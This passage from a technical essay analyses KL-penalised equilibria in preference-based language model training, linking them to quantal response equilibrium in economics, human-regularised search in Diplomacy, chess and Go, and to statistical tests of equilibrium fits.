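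A model that maximizes reward alone collapses, putting all its probability on the highest-scoring text. Their first argument for the penalty is that nobody would want this even if the reward were perfect. The argument is weaker for preference games, because an unpenalized equilibrium already mixes responses when the best ones form a cycle. But if one response beats every other 51% of the time, the unpenalized policy gives only that response, and a prior would preserve some variety.

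The Bayesian form doesn't determine how large τ should be. At τ = 0.1, a win-rate advantage of 0.1 multiplies a response's odds by 2.7. At τ = 0.008, the value Munos and colleagues used, it multiplies them by about 270,000. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) describes a strong penalty as a modest update. But in ordinary Bayesian inference, the amount of evidence determines the size of the update. If a developer estimates P from a million comparisons instead of a thousand, the estimate becomes more accurate, but the formula doesn't make τ smaller. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that their view so far offers little guidance on such settings.

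### Evidence that depends on the answer

In a game, the likelihood contains the win rate against π*, so the evidence depends on the posterior. The KL-anchored equilibrium is the policy that equals the posterior computed from win rates against itself. In the three-response cycle, the prior odds of A against C are 6 to 1. Against a rival that plays μ, C's win rate is 0.03 higher than A's, which at τ = 0.1 would multiply C's relative odds by 1.35. Against π*, C's win rate is 0.128 higher and the factor is 3.6, which reduces the odds of A against C to 1.7 to 1.

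Some familiar properties of Bayesian updating then fail. With fixed rewards, a developer can update once at τ = 0.1, use the result as the new reference, and update again at τ = 0.1. This gives the same policy as a single update at τ = 0.05, because the exponents add. In the three-response cycle, the single update at τ = 0.05 gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.413, 0.244 and 0.343. The two updates at τ = 0.1 give 0.336, 0.254 and 0.410, so C replaces A as the most common response. The results differ because the two smaller updates use win rates against different policies.

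Finding the consistent posterior takes small steps. The method of Sokota and colleagues has a simple form when the step size is η:

π_new(y) ∝ [π_old(y) × μ(y)^(τη) × exp(η P(y ≻ π_old))]^(1/(1 + τη))

Each step adds a little evidence to the current policy and then pulls the result back toward the original prior. Sokota and colleagues prove that in two-player zero-sum games, with small enough steps, the policies converge exponentially fast to a unique solution, whether or not μ is uniform. In the coordination game described earlier, three different policies were each the correct posterior given the evidence they produced, so the prior and the payoff didn't determine a single posterior.

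### Priors in the economics of choice

Economists have derived the logit rule from costs as well as from random shocks, and these derivations can include a prior. In *Probabilistic Choice as a Result of Mistakes*, Mattsson and Weibull (2000) model a person who must make an effort to carry out the choice she wants. They derive an effort cost from a set of axioms, show that it produces the logit rule, and offer it as a foundation for quantal response in games. If the cost is τ times the KL divergence from some default behavior, the best-reply formula follows, with the default as μ.

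The two accounts value a set of options differently. Suppose someone has 100 identical options, each worth 0.5, and τ is 0.1. If the randomness comes from shocks to the payoffs, she can pick the option with the largest shock, and her expected payoff is about 0.96. In the effort account with a uniform default, the 100 options together are worth 0.5, the same as one. The effort account seems to suit a language model's responses better, since a hundred paraphrases of an answer are not much more useful than one.

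A related literature interprets the penalty as the effort of thinking. *Thermodynamics as a theory of decision-making with information-processing costs* (2013) measures the effort of processing information by relative entropy, another name for KL divergence. Ortega (2024), in *Why does every choice come with an entropy tax?*, describes it as a tax on moving from what a person initially believes to what she chooses after deliberation. This explanation applies poorly to a finished language model, because sampling a response from π* takes about as much computation as sampling one from μ.

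Rational inattention goes further by explaining where the prior weights come from. In this theory people don't know what their options are worth, and they pay for each unit of information about them. Matějka and McKay (2011), in *Rational Inattention to Discrete Choices*, show that the best strategy leads to a modified logit rule:

Pr(option i) ∝ w(i) exp(vᵢ/τ)

Here vᵢ is the option's true value, τ is the penalty per unit of information, and w(i) is how often the person chooses option i on average across all situations. The rule has the same form as the best reply with w in place of μ, but the person's own best strategy determines w.

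Suppose a commuter can take a train, always worth 0.5, or drive, which is worth 1 when the road is clear and 0 when it isn't. The road is clear on 30% of days, and each nat (the natural-logarithm unit) of information she gets about it reduces her payoff by 0.25. She does best by driving on 70% of clear days and 4% of bad ones, which is 24% of days overall. If each nat reduced her payoff by more than about 0.59, she would never drive and never check the road. Now suppose a new road makes 80% of days clear. Her weight on driving should rise from 0.24 to 0.89, and she should drive on 98% of clear days. If she kept the old weight, she would still drive on only 70% of them.

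Pretraining fits μ to a body of text, and μ is then frozen, so nothing ensures that it is the best default for the prompts and preferences that come later. A developer could keep replacing μ with the resulting equilibrium, but for a single prompt this could stop only at a policy whose responses all win equally often, as in an ordinary mixed equilibrium. The prior-knowledge reading therefore works only if μ contains information from outside the preference game, and somebody has to check that this information is good.

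### Search that stays close to human play

The best evidence for this reading comes from games that many people have played. Jacob and colleagues started from a weakness of programs that imitate people. The Maia chess programs learn to predict the moves of players at a given rating, but the version trained on players rated 1900 to 1999 plays hundreds of rating points below them because it copies their moves without planning ahead as they do. Programs that learn from self-play are much stronger than people but often choose moves that people find strange.

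Jacob and colleagues combined the two with Monte Carlo tree search, which explores possible continuations and concentrates on moves that are likely under the imitation policy or have turned out well so far. A setting controls how much weight the imitation policy has in the search. The table shows how often the most probable move matched the one a person played.

| Players predicted | Imitation alone | Search, best setting | Search, weakest pull toward imitation |
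|---|---|---|---|
| Chess, rated about 1100 | 51.1% | 51.3% | 47.4% |
| Chess, rated about 1500 | 52.4% | 52.9% | 50.1% |
| Chess, rated about 1900 | 53.2% | 54.3% | 52.4% |
| Go professionals | 57.8% | 58.5% | 57.1% |

The gains are small, but the standard errors are only about 0.1 points. Some settings also predict people better than the imitation policy does while beating it in more than 90% of games. One would expect this if both the prior and the payoff contain information about human play. The improvement in chess is largest for the strongest players, who presumably plan the most.

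However, tree search approximately penalizes KL(μ‖π) instead of KL(π‖μ), so it doesn't compute the best reply used in a KL-anchored equilibrium. The resulting policy is proportional to μ(y)/(c − payoff), where the constant c makes the probabilities add up to 1. The reversed penalty mainly discourages dropping actions that people take, and it discourages new actions less than the usual penalty does. In the earlier example where the reference gives a response a probability of 0.001, raising that probability to one half gives a penalty of 2.76 under the usual divergence and 0.69 under the reversed one. Jacob and colleagues report that the exact form of the penalty mattered little in their applications.

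For Diplomacy they developed an algorithm with the usual direction, piKL-hedge. Diplomacy's seven players compete for 34 supply centers on a map of Europe, and all of them write their orders at the same time. In the no-press version, players cannot talk. On each turn, the program samples up to 30 likely actions for every player from the imitation policy, and a network trained on human games estimates the payoffs. It then simulates many rounds of play. In round t, each player's policy is

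π(a) ∝ exp([Q(a) + τ log μ(a)] / [1/(ηt) + τ])

where Q(a) is the average payoff that action a would have earned against the others' choices so far, and η is a learning rate. As the rounds continue, 1/(ηt) shrinks toward zero and leaves μ(a) exp(Q(a)/τ). The program plays the average of its policies over all the rounds.

The two earlier theorems, on closeness to μ and to a Nash equilibrium, apply to this average. Its KL divergence from μ is at most (D + R/T)/τ, where D is an upper limit on the rewards and R is the player's regret, the extra penalized payoff that the best fixed policy would have earned over the T rounds. With a suitable learning rate, R/T goes to zero and the bound approaches D/τ. In the two-player zero-sum case, neither player can gain more than τ times a constant by switching. *DipLLM* (Xu, Chai and colleagues, 2025) gives this constant as log(1/μ), evaluated at the action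 least likely under μ. In the three-response cycle at τ = 0.1, that bound is 0.23, while a rival that switches to C gains 0.094.

Jacob and colleagues tested how well the program predicts people on 226 human games, since neither theorem addresses this. They also measured each version's strength over 700 games against six copies of the imitation policy. At a penalty strength of 0.1, the program predicted human orders about as accurately as the imitation policy and scored 1.4 times as much. At 0.001, it scored about 5% higher than search with no penalty and was about 6% more accurate. In games against a varied pool of programs, the 0.001 version scored 32.9%, unpenalized search 31.3%, and the imitation policy 7.9%. The lead over unpenalized search may be due to chance, since the standard errors were up to 0.7 points.

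Using the payoff made the program stronger, but unlike in chess and Go, the penalized search did not clearly predict people better than imitation alone (μ). The comparison with unpenalized search also understates the value of human data, because both searches chose from the same 30 human-like actions and so used some prior knowledge before any penalty applied.

### Players of different types

Bakhtin and colleagues replaced the single penalty strength with a distribution of strengths and called the new algorithm DiL-piKL. They interpret each strength as a type of player. The stronger a type's penalty, the more closely it follows the imitation policy and the less it pursues its payoff. Players don't know each other's types in advance. In the quantal response literature, Rogers and colleagues had similarly let players differ in precision.

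As with differences in precision, no single strength fits such a mixture at every payoff. Suppose an action pays 0.3 more than the alternative, but μ gives it a probability of only 1%. A type with a strength of 0.01 nearly always chooses this action, but a type with a strength of 0.1 chooses it only 17% of the time. The mixture can therefore include people who keep following habit even when another action pays much more.

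The program doesn't have to play like the people it models. When computing the equilibrium, Bakhtin and colleagues drew every player's penalty strength from 0.0001, 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1. The program played its own policy with a penalty strength of 0.0001, except on the first turn, when they used stronger penalties to get more varied and human-like openings. They also used the algorithm in self-play training to learn how good each position is, assuming the game continues with a mixture of human-like and strong play. They trained two versions of the program, which they call Diplodocus. Diplodocus-High trained with types of strength 0.01 and 0.1, and Diplodocus-Low with 0.0001 and 0.1.

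They then ran a 200-game tournament with 62 people, from beginners to experts. Each game had six people and one program, and the people knew that a program was playing but not which player it was. Four programs played 50 games each. BRBot had trained to beat players who follow the imitation policy, and DORA had trained by self-play with no human data. An equal share of the score would be 14.3%.

| Player | Games | Average score | Rank by Elo rating (of 43) |
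|---|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | 50 | 27% ± 4% | 1 |
| Highest-ranked person | 13 | 25% ± 6% | 2 |
| Diplodocus-Low | 50 | 26% ± 4% | 3 |
| BRBot | 50 | 23% ± 4% | 6 |
| DORA | 50 | 13% ± 3% | 32 |

Three expert players also judged the programs' moves without knowing which program had made them. All three chose a version of Diplodocus as the strongest and as the one they would most like to cooperate with.

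The tournament strongly supports using human data. DORA, which was trained by self-play without human data, scored less than an equal share, although this method had produced superhuman play in a two-player version of the game. The evidence for the penalized equilibrium is weaker. Bakhtin and colleagues note that the margins of error are too large to show that Diplodocus is better than the best people, or to distinguish its performance clearly from BRBot's. But in a separate test against a pool of other programs, the two versions of Diplodocus scored 29% and 28%, and BRBot scored 18%.

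The winning program used μ mostly to describe the other players, while its own play followed the payoff almost entirely. In a preference game for language models, however, both players are copies of the policy in training and people act only as judges, so a developer can't justify the penalty by saying that the rival will probably play like μ.

### Words, cars and cards

A language model's human readers share conventions about what words mean. *Regularized Conventions* (Jacob, Farina and Andreas, 2023) uses piKL to model how people communicate. A speaker with a meaning in mind chooses an utterance, a listener chooses an interpretation, and both succeed if the interpretation matches the meaning. Each incurs a KL penalty for departing from the words' default meanings.

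One of their examples is the word "some", which people usually take to mean "not all" even though it is literally true when "all" is. In a simplified version with two words, by default a speaker who means "all" says "some" or "all" equally often, and a listener who hears "some" considers both meanings equally likely. If success is worth 1 and τ is 0.5 for each choice, the equilibrium listener takes "some" to mean "not all" 84% of the time. At τ = 0.25 this rises to 98%. The payoff rewards giving the words different meanings, and the defaults determine which word gets which meaning. Without the defaults, swapping the two words would work equally well.

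Jacob, Farina and Andreas compared the equilibrium model's predictions with human judgments in four small reference tasks, using the best settings for each model tested. The correlation was 95.96%, compared with 95.07% for rational speech acts, a standard model in which speaker and listener reason about each other, and 73.57% for a listener who uses only literal meanings. The equilibrium model's whole advantage over rational speech acts came from one task. In a larger test, the models had to identify which of three colors a person was describing. The equilibrium model was right 83.62% of the time, rational speech acts 83.41%, and the literal listener 83.34%, so nearly all the accuracy came from the prior.

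Safe driving also depends on convention. Cornelisse and Vinitsky (2024), in *Human-compatible driving partners through data-regularized self-play reinforcement learning*, trained an imitation policy on 30 minutes of human driving. They then trained simulated cars by self-play, rewarding them only for reaching a destination and penalizing them for departing from the imitation policy. In unseen scenes where the other cars repeated recorded human trajectories, the cars collided 14.65% of the time, compared with 27.3% for cars trained without the penalty. The imitation policy alone had a similar collision rate, 14.4%, but reached its destination only 44% of the time, compared with 76% for the cars trained with the penalty.

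Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, used far more simulated driving. With an imitation policy trained on 30 minutes of data, the penalty reduced at-fault collisions from 2.1% to 0.7%, compared with 1.6% for an imitation-based method trained on 52 days of driving. Cars trained without the penalty also rushed, finishing in 38 time steps on average instead of 64. The reward did not specify a normal pace, and the human data supplied one. A standard realism score rose from 0.680 to 0.725 but did not improve with more human data. With only 10 minutes of data, the total collision rate was 3.9%, worse than the 2.7% without the penalty. Cornelisse and colleagues say it is unclear how sensitive the method is to the quality of the imitation policy. The recorded drivers couldn't react to the trained cars, so the tests measure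 how well the cars fit in with past human behavior.

Results from the cooperative card game Hanabi are less favorable. Players see everyone's cards except their own and rely on hints, whose meaning depends heavily on convention. In *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*, Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025) built stand-ins for human players by training them to imitate more than 100,000 two-player games, then applying penalized self-play. Self-play raised average scores by 3 to 4 points, to about 23 out of 25. But the two-player stand-ins were 3 and 8 percentage points less accurate than pure imitation at predicting human moves.

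The same method did badly when it had only 1,858 human games to learn from. It averaged 12.8 points with the stand-ins, while a method designed for unfamiliar partners averaged 21.0 without using any human data. The penalized policy still predicted human moves better than that method did, so a prior can improve prediction without making the policy a good partner.

The driving and Hanabi experiments all use the reversed divergence, KL(μ‖π). They support the general idea of combining a human prior with a payoff, but the policies they produce are not KL-anchored equilibria.

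### Imitating players and imitating text

In all these games, μ predicts what people do in the same task, whereas a pretrained language model predicts what text comes next, which may be a poor guide to how people play. Xu and colleagues trained a language model toward the piKL equilibrium in Diplomacy, but their μ was a small network that imitates human Diplomacy players. Their method chooses each turn's orders one at a time, much as a language model writes one token at a time. The value of each order accounts for all the ways the remaining orders could be chosen, and Xu and colleagues prove that the separate choices combine into the original piKL policy.

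The language model, choosing orders in this way, scored 9.9% against six copies of the small network before training and 29.4% afterward. Before training, it also assigned low probability to the two main opening moves in the equilibrium, so the penalty would have favored its poor openings if Xu and colleagues had used the untrained model as μ. In two-player Hanabi, Dizdarević and colleagues found that DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from early 2025, averaged 5.4 points with the human stand-ins, and 9.9 when the prompt described the players' conventions. Newer models may have learned more about both games, but a developer would need to test that before using one as a prior.

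The match is better for ordinary writing, since people wrote the text that the model imitates. But μ estimates how likely someone is to write a response, not how good the response is. Fine-tuning on demonstrations brings the two closer by making μ predict what the demonstrators would write. Korbak and colleagues list offensive language, social bias and dishonesty among the features that language models pick up from their training data, so the prior contains these along with knowledge of grammar and convention.

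The equilibrium formula treats the useful and harmful parts of μ alike. Suppose a prompt asks for a story about a surgeon, and μ makes the surgeon a man nine times as often as a woman. If judges like both versions equally, the policy keeps the 9-to-1 ratio at every penalty strength, just as it did for paraphrases. If judges prefer the rarer version 52% of the time, its share rises to 12% at τ = 0.1 and to 58% at τ = 0.008.

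Preferences can correct a prior only where they differ from it. Cornelisse and Vinitsky used noisy human driving data, and replaying the recorded actions took cars off the road more than 12% of the time. After self-play on the training scenes, cars trained with the penalty left the road in about 4% of cases, because leaving the road ended the attempt and lost the reward. If judges don't mind a stereotype in the prior, their preferences don't provide a comparable reward for removing it.

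## Can a good fit tell the views apart?

A policy that fits the equilibrium formula is equally consistent with all three views. Economists have argued about the value of a good fit since 2003, when Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok first circulated their paper on quantal response equilibrium. Much of that argument applies to the reference policy μ.

### What one game can show

Haile and colleagues proved that payoff shocks with equal means can reproduce any behavior that gives every action some probability. Applied work nearly always assumes that these shocks are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.), but relaxing either half of that assumption is enough for the result. The shocks can be independent but follow different distributions, or follow the same distribution but depend on each other.

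Suppose a player has two actions. Given how the other players behave, action 1 has an expected payoff of 1 and action 2 has an expected payoff of 2, yet the player takes action 1 in 90% of rounds. We can reproduce this with payoff shocks that average zero. Let the shock to action 2 be +0.3 or −0.3 with equal probability, and let the shock to action 1 be +1.6 with probability 0.9 and −14.4 with probability 0.1. When the shock to action 1 is positive, which happens 90% of the time, action 1 is worth 2.6 and action 2 is worth at most 2.3, so the player takes action 1. When the shock is negative, the player takes action 2. Changing the size of the negative shock, and adjusting the probabilities to keep the average at zero, would produce any other percentage. Choosing shocks this way for every player makes the whole pattern of behavior an equilibrium.

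Goeree and colleagues give a version in which both shocks have the same distribution. On a clock with 20 hours, the shock to action 2 is a random time, and the shock to action 1 is the time two hours later. Both are uniform between 0 and 20 (subtracting 10 from each would make them average zero). But action 1's shock is larger by 2 unless the later time passes 20 and restarts from 0, so action 1 again wins 90% of the time.

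More rounds of the same game don't help, because the construction matches whatever frequencies the experiment produces. Haile and colleagues were objecting to a common way of arguing for quantal response equilibrium, not to the equilibrium itself. In that argument, a researcher estimates the precision that best fits one game and then points to the close match. The fit can't be worse than that of Nash equilibrium, because Nash equilibrium is the special case without noise.

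Haile and colleagues accepted that i.i.d. logit shocks can be very restrictive. With three actions, behavior has two free probabilities, and the logit equilibria usually form only a curve among the possible pairs. But in one three-action game that McKelvey and Palfrey studied, the logit rule gives one unattractive action almost no probability and allows nearly any split between the other two in which the better one is more common. Haile and colleagues recommend working out which behavior a model could have ruled out before treating a good fit as impressive. They also note that researchers who run several versions of a game usually estimate a new precision for each one, which prevents the comparison across versions that would test the theory.

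### The reply

In their 2005 reply, Goeree and colleagues accepted the theorem but saw no reason to allow arbitrary shocks. A rule that picks the worse action nine times out of ten is a weak form of anti-rationality, which quantal response was not proposed to describe. Their regular quantal response equilibrium therefore imposes the four conditions described earlier, including monotonicity, directly on the response rule. I.i.d. shocks that can take any value guarantee all four conditions, and so does the weaker assumption of interchangeability, under which swapping the shocks between actions leaves their joint distribution unchanged.

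These conditions can rule out a lot even in one game. In a version of matching pennies, the row player earns 9 for up-left and 1 for down-right, and loses 1 otherwise. The column player loses 1 in those two cases and earns 1 otherwise. Up is better for the row player if the column player chooses left more than one-sixth of the time, and left is better for the column player if the row player chooses up less than half the time. If the row player chose up less than half the time, the column player would choose left more than half the time. Up would then be the better choice, so a regular row player would choose it more than half the time, which is a contradiction. The row player must therefore choose up at least half the time, and the column player must choose left between one-sixth and one-half of the time. Only one-sixth of all possible pairs of probabilities satisfy both.

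However, a logit model with a separate precision for each player can fit every point in that region. A good fit with two free precisions therefore shows only that the players satisfied the four conditions.

By 2018, Goeree and colleagues were replying more sharply that the criticism was irrelevant, because practically every application assumes i.i.d. shocks and uses several treatments. This settles the logical question, but i.i.d. shocks are still an assumption about people, and it can be wrong. *Statistical Equilibrium of Optimistic Beliefs* (2025) drops the assumption for this reason. The 2005 reply contains a plausible kind of exception. Suppose three options are worth 1, 2 and 3, and a player is very unsure about the value of the first but knows the other two almost exactly. If the standard deviation of the first shock is about 3.2, the player chooses the first option about 26% of the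 time and the second almost never, although the second is worth more.

The reply doesn't apply to the KL-anchored equilibrium. Unless μ is uniform, the equivalent payoff shocks have unequal means, so they aren't i.i.d., and the policy can violate monotonicity. *Quantal Response Equilibrium with Symmetry* adds a condition called label independence, under which only an action's payoff matters, not its name. Developers include μ because it treats two responses differently even when they win equally often, which label independence rules out. Any testable content therefore has to come from something other than these conditions.

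### A reference policy chosen after the fact

As mentioned earlier, a freely chosen μ can make any policy π that gives every response some probability the equilibrium, at any τ. The choice that does so is

μ(y) ∝ π(y) exp(−P(y ≻ π)/τ)

When this μ goes into the equilibrium formula, the two exponentials cancel and leave π.

In the three-response cycle, for example, a policy could give A, B and C probabilities of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1. The preferences don't favor B, and A beats this policy 71% of the time. Yet the policy is the equilibrium at τ = 0.1 if μ is (0.008, 0.491, 0.501), and at τ = 1 if μ is (0.081, 0.797, 0.123). We therefore can't infer μ or τ from the policy alone. We can't infer the preferences either, because the same calculation works for any other preference model. Haile and colleagues drew the same conclusion about payoffs from their theorem, but thought this was hardly a problem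 in laboratories, where the experimenter sets the payoffs.

The derivation works because μ has as many free probabilities as the policy being explained. A theory with a less flexible default can fail to fit the data. The logit version of *The Focal Quantal Response Equilibrium* (2023) lets players favor focal actions, but it has at most one more free parameter than the game has players, and choice frequencies from two 2×2 games are enough to reject it. The Diplomacy work avoided the problem by training the imitation policy on human games before using it to predict other games.

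### Testing a policy when μ is known

A developer who trained a model knows μ exactly. Taking logarithms of the equilibrium formula gives

log[π*(y)/μ(y)] = P(y ≻ π*)/τ − log Z

If we plot each response's log-ratio (the left-hand side) against its win rate, the points must lie on a straight line with slope 1/τ. In the three-response cycle at τ = 0.1, C's win rate is 0.128 higher than A's, so its log-ratio is 1.28 higher. If the developer also knows τ, the fit has no free parameters.

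The uniform Nash policy fails this test. All three responses beat it exactly half the time, but their log-ratios are −0.59, 0.11 and 1.20, so the points form a vertical line.

*Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026) gives the corresponding relation for reward-based training, where the difference between two responses' rewards equals the penalty strength times the difference between their log-ratios. Comparing pairs is convenient because Z cancels. In a preference game, win rates against the final policy replace rewards.

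A developer could run the test on a language model by taking a few hundred responses to one prompt, some from the trained policy and some from μ. The log-ratios are easy to compute because both models give the probability of every token. To estimate the win rates, the developer would sample rival responses from the trained policy and use the preference model from training to compare each test response with every rival. Comparisons by human judges would instead test whether the preference model is right. Each prompt has its own Z and so its own intercept, but the slope must be the same for every prompt.

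Sampling error is the main difficulty. With 100 rivals, the standard error of a win rate can reach 0.05. This produces an error of 0.5 in the log-ratio at τ = 0.1, which is tolerable, but more than 6 at τ = 0.008. Using the same rivals for every response would cancel part of the error. The developer should also plot the win rate on the vertical axis against the log-ratio on the horizontal axis and check for a slope of τ, because random error in the horizontal variable would flatten the fitted line.

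If the log-ratio follows a curve when plotted against the win rate, the developer may have used the reversed divergence, KL(μ‖π), which makes μ(y)/π(y) linear in the win rate instead. A policy trained briefly against a fixed rival without a penalty would give a straight line if the developer measured win rates against that rival, but the slope would be the number of steps times the step size.

A single number can summarize the distance from the line. *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) defines a policy's regularized suboptimality as the most a rival could gain over it, with both penalties included. By the best-reply formula, this equals τKL(π‖π̂), where π̂ is the best reply to π. The logarithm in this divergence is the gap between a response's log-ratio and the value the formula requires, so suboptimality is τ times the average gap. The uniform policy's suboptimality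 is 0.024.

*Revisiting Regularized Policy Optimization for Stable and Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a comparable check on a much smaller problem, a count-up game simple enough to solve backward from the end. The learned policy and its action values converged to the exact quantal response equilibrium. The game has no pretrained reference policy, so the result supports only the case of a uniform reference policy.

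Passing the test would show that training reached the intended equilibrium, but not that the policy makes mistakes or that μ is safe or well informed, because the straight line follows from the objective regardless of why the developer chose it. In laboratory experiments, by contrast, nobody gave people a formula to maximize, so we can learn something about them from a good fit.

### Tests across several games

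Haile and colleagues proposed testing people by changing the game and assuming that the distribution of shocks stays the same, which is called invariance. One of their tests removes an action in games where this leaves the opponent's behavior unchanged. The player should then be at least as likely as before to choose each remaining action.

Melo, Pogorelskiy and Shum (2016), in *Testing the Quantal Response Hypothesis*, developed a test that changes the payoffs instead. Let u₀ and u₁ be a player's expected payoffs in two games, and π₀ and π₁ the player's choice probabilities. Under invariance, any quantal response equilibrium satisfies

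Σ [u₁(y) − u₀(y)] [π₁(y) − π₀(y)] ≥ 0

Probability must move, on balance, toward the actions whose payoffs rose. With more than two games and more than two actions, comparing the games in a cycle gives further inequalities. The full set of inequalities is called cyclic monotonicity, and it holds for any distribution of shocks, logit or not.

Melo and colleagues tested quantal response equilibrium on 96 students at the University of California, Irvine. The students played up to four card-matching games with three actions each, and only the row player's payoffs differed between games. The pooled data clearly rejected quantal response equilibrium, with a test statistic of 68.2 against a critical value of 30.0. Row players accounted for all of the violations. When the researchers tested each student separately, assuming that the student expected opponents to play as the student had in the other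 role, they rejected the hypothesis for only 29 of the 96. Allowing for risk aversion changed little.

Neither result is decisive. The pooled test assumes everyone has the same shocks, and students in only one of the three sessions played all four games, so the test partly compares different people. The individual tests have little data, since each student played only 40 rounds. As Melo and colleagues point out, they also no longer test an equilibrium, because they check only whether a student responds sensibly to some belief about the opponents.

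Hoelzemann, Webb and Xie (2024) collected more data per person and made fewer assumptions in *Non-Parametric Identification and Testing of Quantal Response Equilibrium*. At the University of Vienna, 100 people each played 200 matching pennies games with changing prizes. Their test estimates both the value people place on money and the distribution of their errors, then checks whether the same estimates work for different combinations of prizes.

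| Assumptions | Test statistic, all players | Share of individuals rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Money valued linearly, logit errors | 245.7 | 70% |
| Only the value of money estimated | 181.5 | about 50% |
| Only the error distribution estimated | 94.7 | about 50% |
| Both estimated | 93.8 | 30% |

The test rejected quantal response equilibrium for the whole group under every set of assumptions. Yet with a flexible error distribution, the equilibrium achieved more than 90% of the possible improvement over random guessing. Both can be true because a test with 20,000 choices can detect a small error in a model that predicts well. The individual results are more informative than those from Irvine, because in simulations with 200 choices the test detected players with wrong beliefs about their opponents at least 94% of the time. People made more small errors, fewer medium ones and more very large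 ones than the logit rule predicts, so the estimated errors were not logistic.

Friedman and Ward (2019), in *Stochastic Choice and Noisy Beliefs in Games*, tested the conditions of regular quantal response equilibrium more directly by also asking players what they expected their opponents to do. Given their stated beliefs, both row and column players chose an action more often when its expected payoff rose. But in every matching pennies game, for some beliefs, row players chose the action with the lower expected payoff more than half the time, which violates monotonicity. Friedman and Ward explain this by players undervaluing large payoffs. In 2005, Goeree and colleagues knew of no systematic evidence of such violations, so the finding weakens their case for treating monotonicity as an axiom. Column players also had badly biased beliefs, expecting row players to respond to their own prize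 far more than they did.

In Vienna, people chose the action at the top of the screen too often, as if it paid about €3 more than it did. At the precision that Hoelzemann and colleagues estimated for the logit model, this bias corresponds to a reference policy μ that picks the top action about 65% of the time. They could detect the bias without knowing it in advance because it stayed the same while the prizes changed.

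The same idea works for language models. Suppose a developer trains two policies, π₀ and π₁, with the same μ and τ but different preference models. Let u₀ and u₁ be the responses' win rates against the policy trained on the same preferences. Dividing one equilibrium formula by the other removes μ:

log[π₁(y)/π₀(y)] = [u₁(y) − u₀(y)]/τ + constant

An auditor with access to both policies and both preference models could therefore run the linearity test and estimate τ without seeing μ.

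### Where the views disagree

The views differ on what should happen when circumstances change. The entries in this table are predictions about people, but for a trained policy they are advice, because the developer chooses τ and μ.

| Change | Noisy rationality | Conservatism | Prior knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payoffs become four times as large | Keep τ, so choices become sharper | Raise τ at least fourfold | Raise τ fourfold, so choices stay the same |
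| Preference data grow a hundredfold | Keep τ | Cut τ to about a tenth | Cut τ to about a hundredth |
| A better model of people could replace μ | Use it if it predicts how players err | Use it only after testing it for harm | Use it and rely on it more |
| The opponent has a different τ | Estimate it from the opponent's play | Prepare for an opponent with no penalty | Treat it as how closely the opponent follows human habits |

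At a fixed τ of 0.1, quadrupling a payoff advantage of 0.1 raises a response's odds from 2.7 to 55 times their value under μ. Someone with a fixed precision should likewise favor the better response more strongly as payoffs rise, but the matching pennies players described earlier did not. Goeree and colleagues cite lottery experiments by Susan Laury and Charles Holt in which choices stayed just as variable when payoffs rose from several dollars to several hundred. If noise grows in proportion to the stakes, the noise view predicts unchanged behavior, just as the prior-knowledge view does, so this comparison can't distinguish them. A conservative developer has a different reason to raise τ when the stakes rise, since mistakes about payoffs then do more harm.

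The figures for extra data are rough scaling rules. A hundred times as many comparisons typically makes estimation errors ten times smaller. The imagined adversary's power to change payoffs is proportional to τ, so a tenth of the penalty protects against errors a tenth as large. In Bayesian updating, by contrast, the likelihoods of independent comparisons multiply, so a hundred times as much evidence multiplies the log-likelihood by a hundred. On the noise view, τ describes the player, and better information about payoffs does not make the player more careful.

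The conservative rule also depends on where the new data are. *The Importance of Online Data* (2024) proves that, for reward-based training, the lost reward is at most proportional to the square root of the reward model's mean squared error on responses from μ. However, the constant in that bound depends on how well the data cover all policies within a certain KL divergence of μ, and halving τ doubles that limit. More labels on familiar responses may therefore not justify a smaller τ. More labels of any kind don't justify a smaller τ if the developer is worried about harmful responses that people like.

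Conservatism and the prior-knowledge view disagree most clearly about whether a better human model is an improvement. Suppose a new model predicts forum posts more accurately because it reproduces their insults more faithfully. The new model is a better prior for predicting what people will write, but using it as μ raises both expected harm under μ and the limit on harm under π*. A developer who wants μ to represent good writing would also reject the new model, so anyone who holds the prior-knowledge view needs to specify what the knowledge is about.

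When the penalties differ, each player's policy is still a best reply of the usual form, with that player's own τ. The game still has a unique equilibrium if both penalties are positive, though the two players' policies generally differ. In the three-response cycle, suppose one player has τ = 0.1 and the opponent has no penalty. The penalized player then gives A, B and C probability 1/3 each, which is the ordinary Nash policy, even though its own penalty hasn't changed. The unpenalized opponent plays (0.455, 0.134, 0.411). It will mix all three responses only if they win equally often, which happens only when the penalized player's policy is uniform.

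A developer who wants protection against unrestricted rivals could therefore keep a penalty on the policy but remove it from the training opponent. On the noise view, this would make sense only if real opponents played without noise. *Quantal Response Equilibrium with Symmetry* includes an asymmetric version for cases where some players are noisier than others, for example because they have less experience. On the prior-knowledge view, the developer would estimate the opponent's τ from human play but could still choose a different τ for the policy, as Bakhtin and colleagues did in Diplomacy.

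## Should the penalty remain in the final policy?

Researchers disagree about whether training should end at the KL-anchored equilibrium. *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* treats that equilibrium as the goal, because developers want a policy that follows preferences while staying close to a fixed reference, such as an instruction-following model. Horwitz and colleagues also treat π* as the standard target and say that every game-theoretic training method they discuss is designed to reach it. In *Magnetic Preference Optimization*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) object that an equilibrium computed with a penalty does not reflect people's true preferences. They use the penalty to make training converge, then remove its influence so that the final policy is a Nash equilibrium of the original game.

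Both camps keep a penalty during training, because simple self-play behaves badly without one.

### Why self-play cycles without a penalty

In the simplest form of self-play, the policy plays against a copy of itself instead of a fixed rival. It takes the penalty-free steps described earlier, multiplying each response's probability by exp(η × its win rate), where η is the step size. In the three-response cycle, the most probable response then keeps changing, as it did with repeated best replies. The runs in the table start from μ with η = 5. The last column adds a KL penalty with τ = 0.1, using magnetic mirror descent, which is explained below.

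| Step | A, B, C without a penalty | A, B, C with the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.600, 0.300, 0.100 | 0.600, 0.300, 0.100 |
| 2 | 0.640, 0.047, 0.313 | 0.686, 0.116, 0.198 |
| 4 | 0.119, 0.030, 0.851 | 0.536, 0.109, 0.355 |
| 6 | 0.008, 0.259, 0.732 | 0.439, 0.181, 0.380 |
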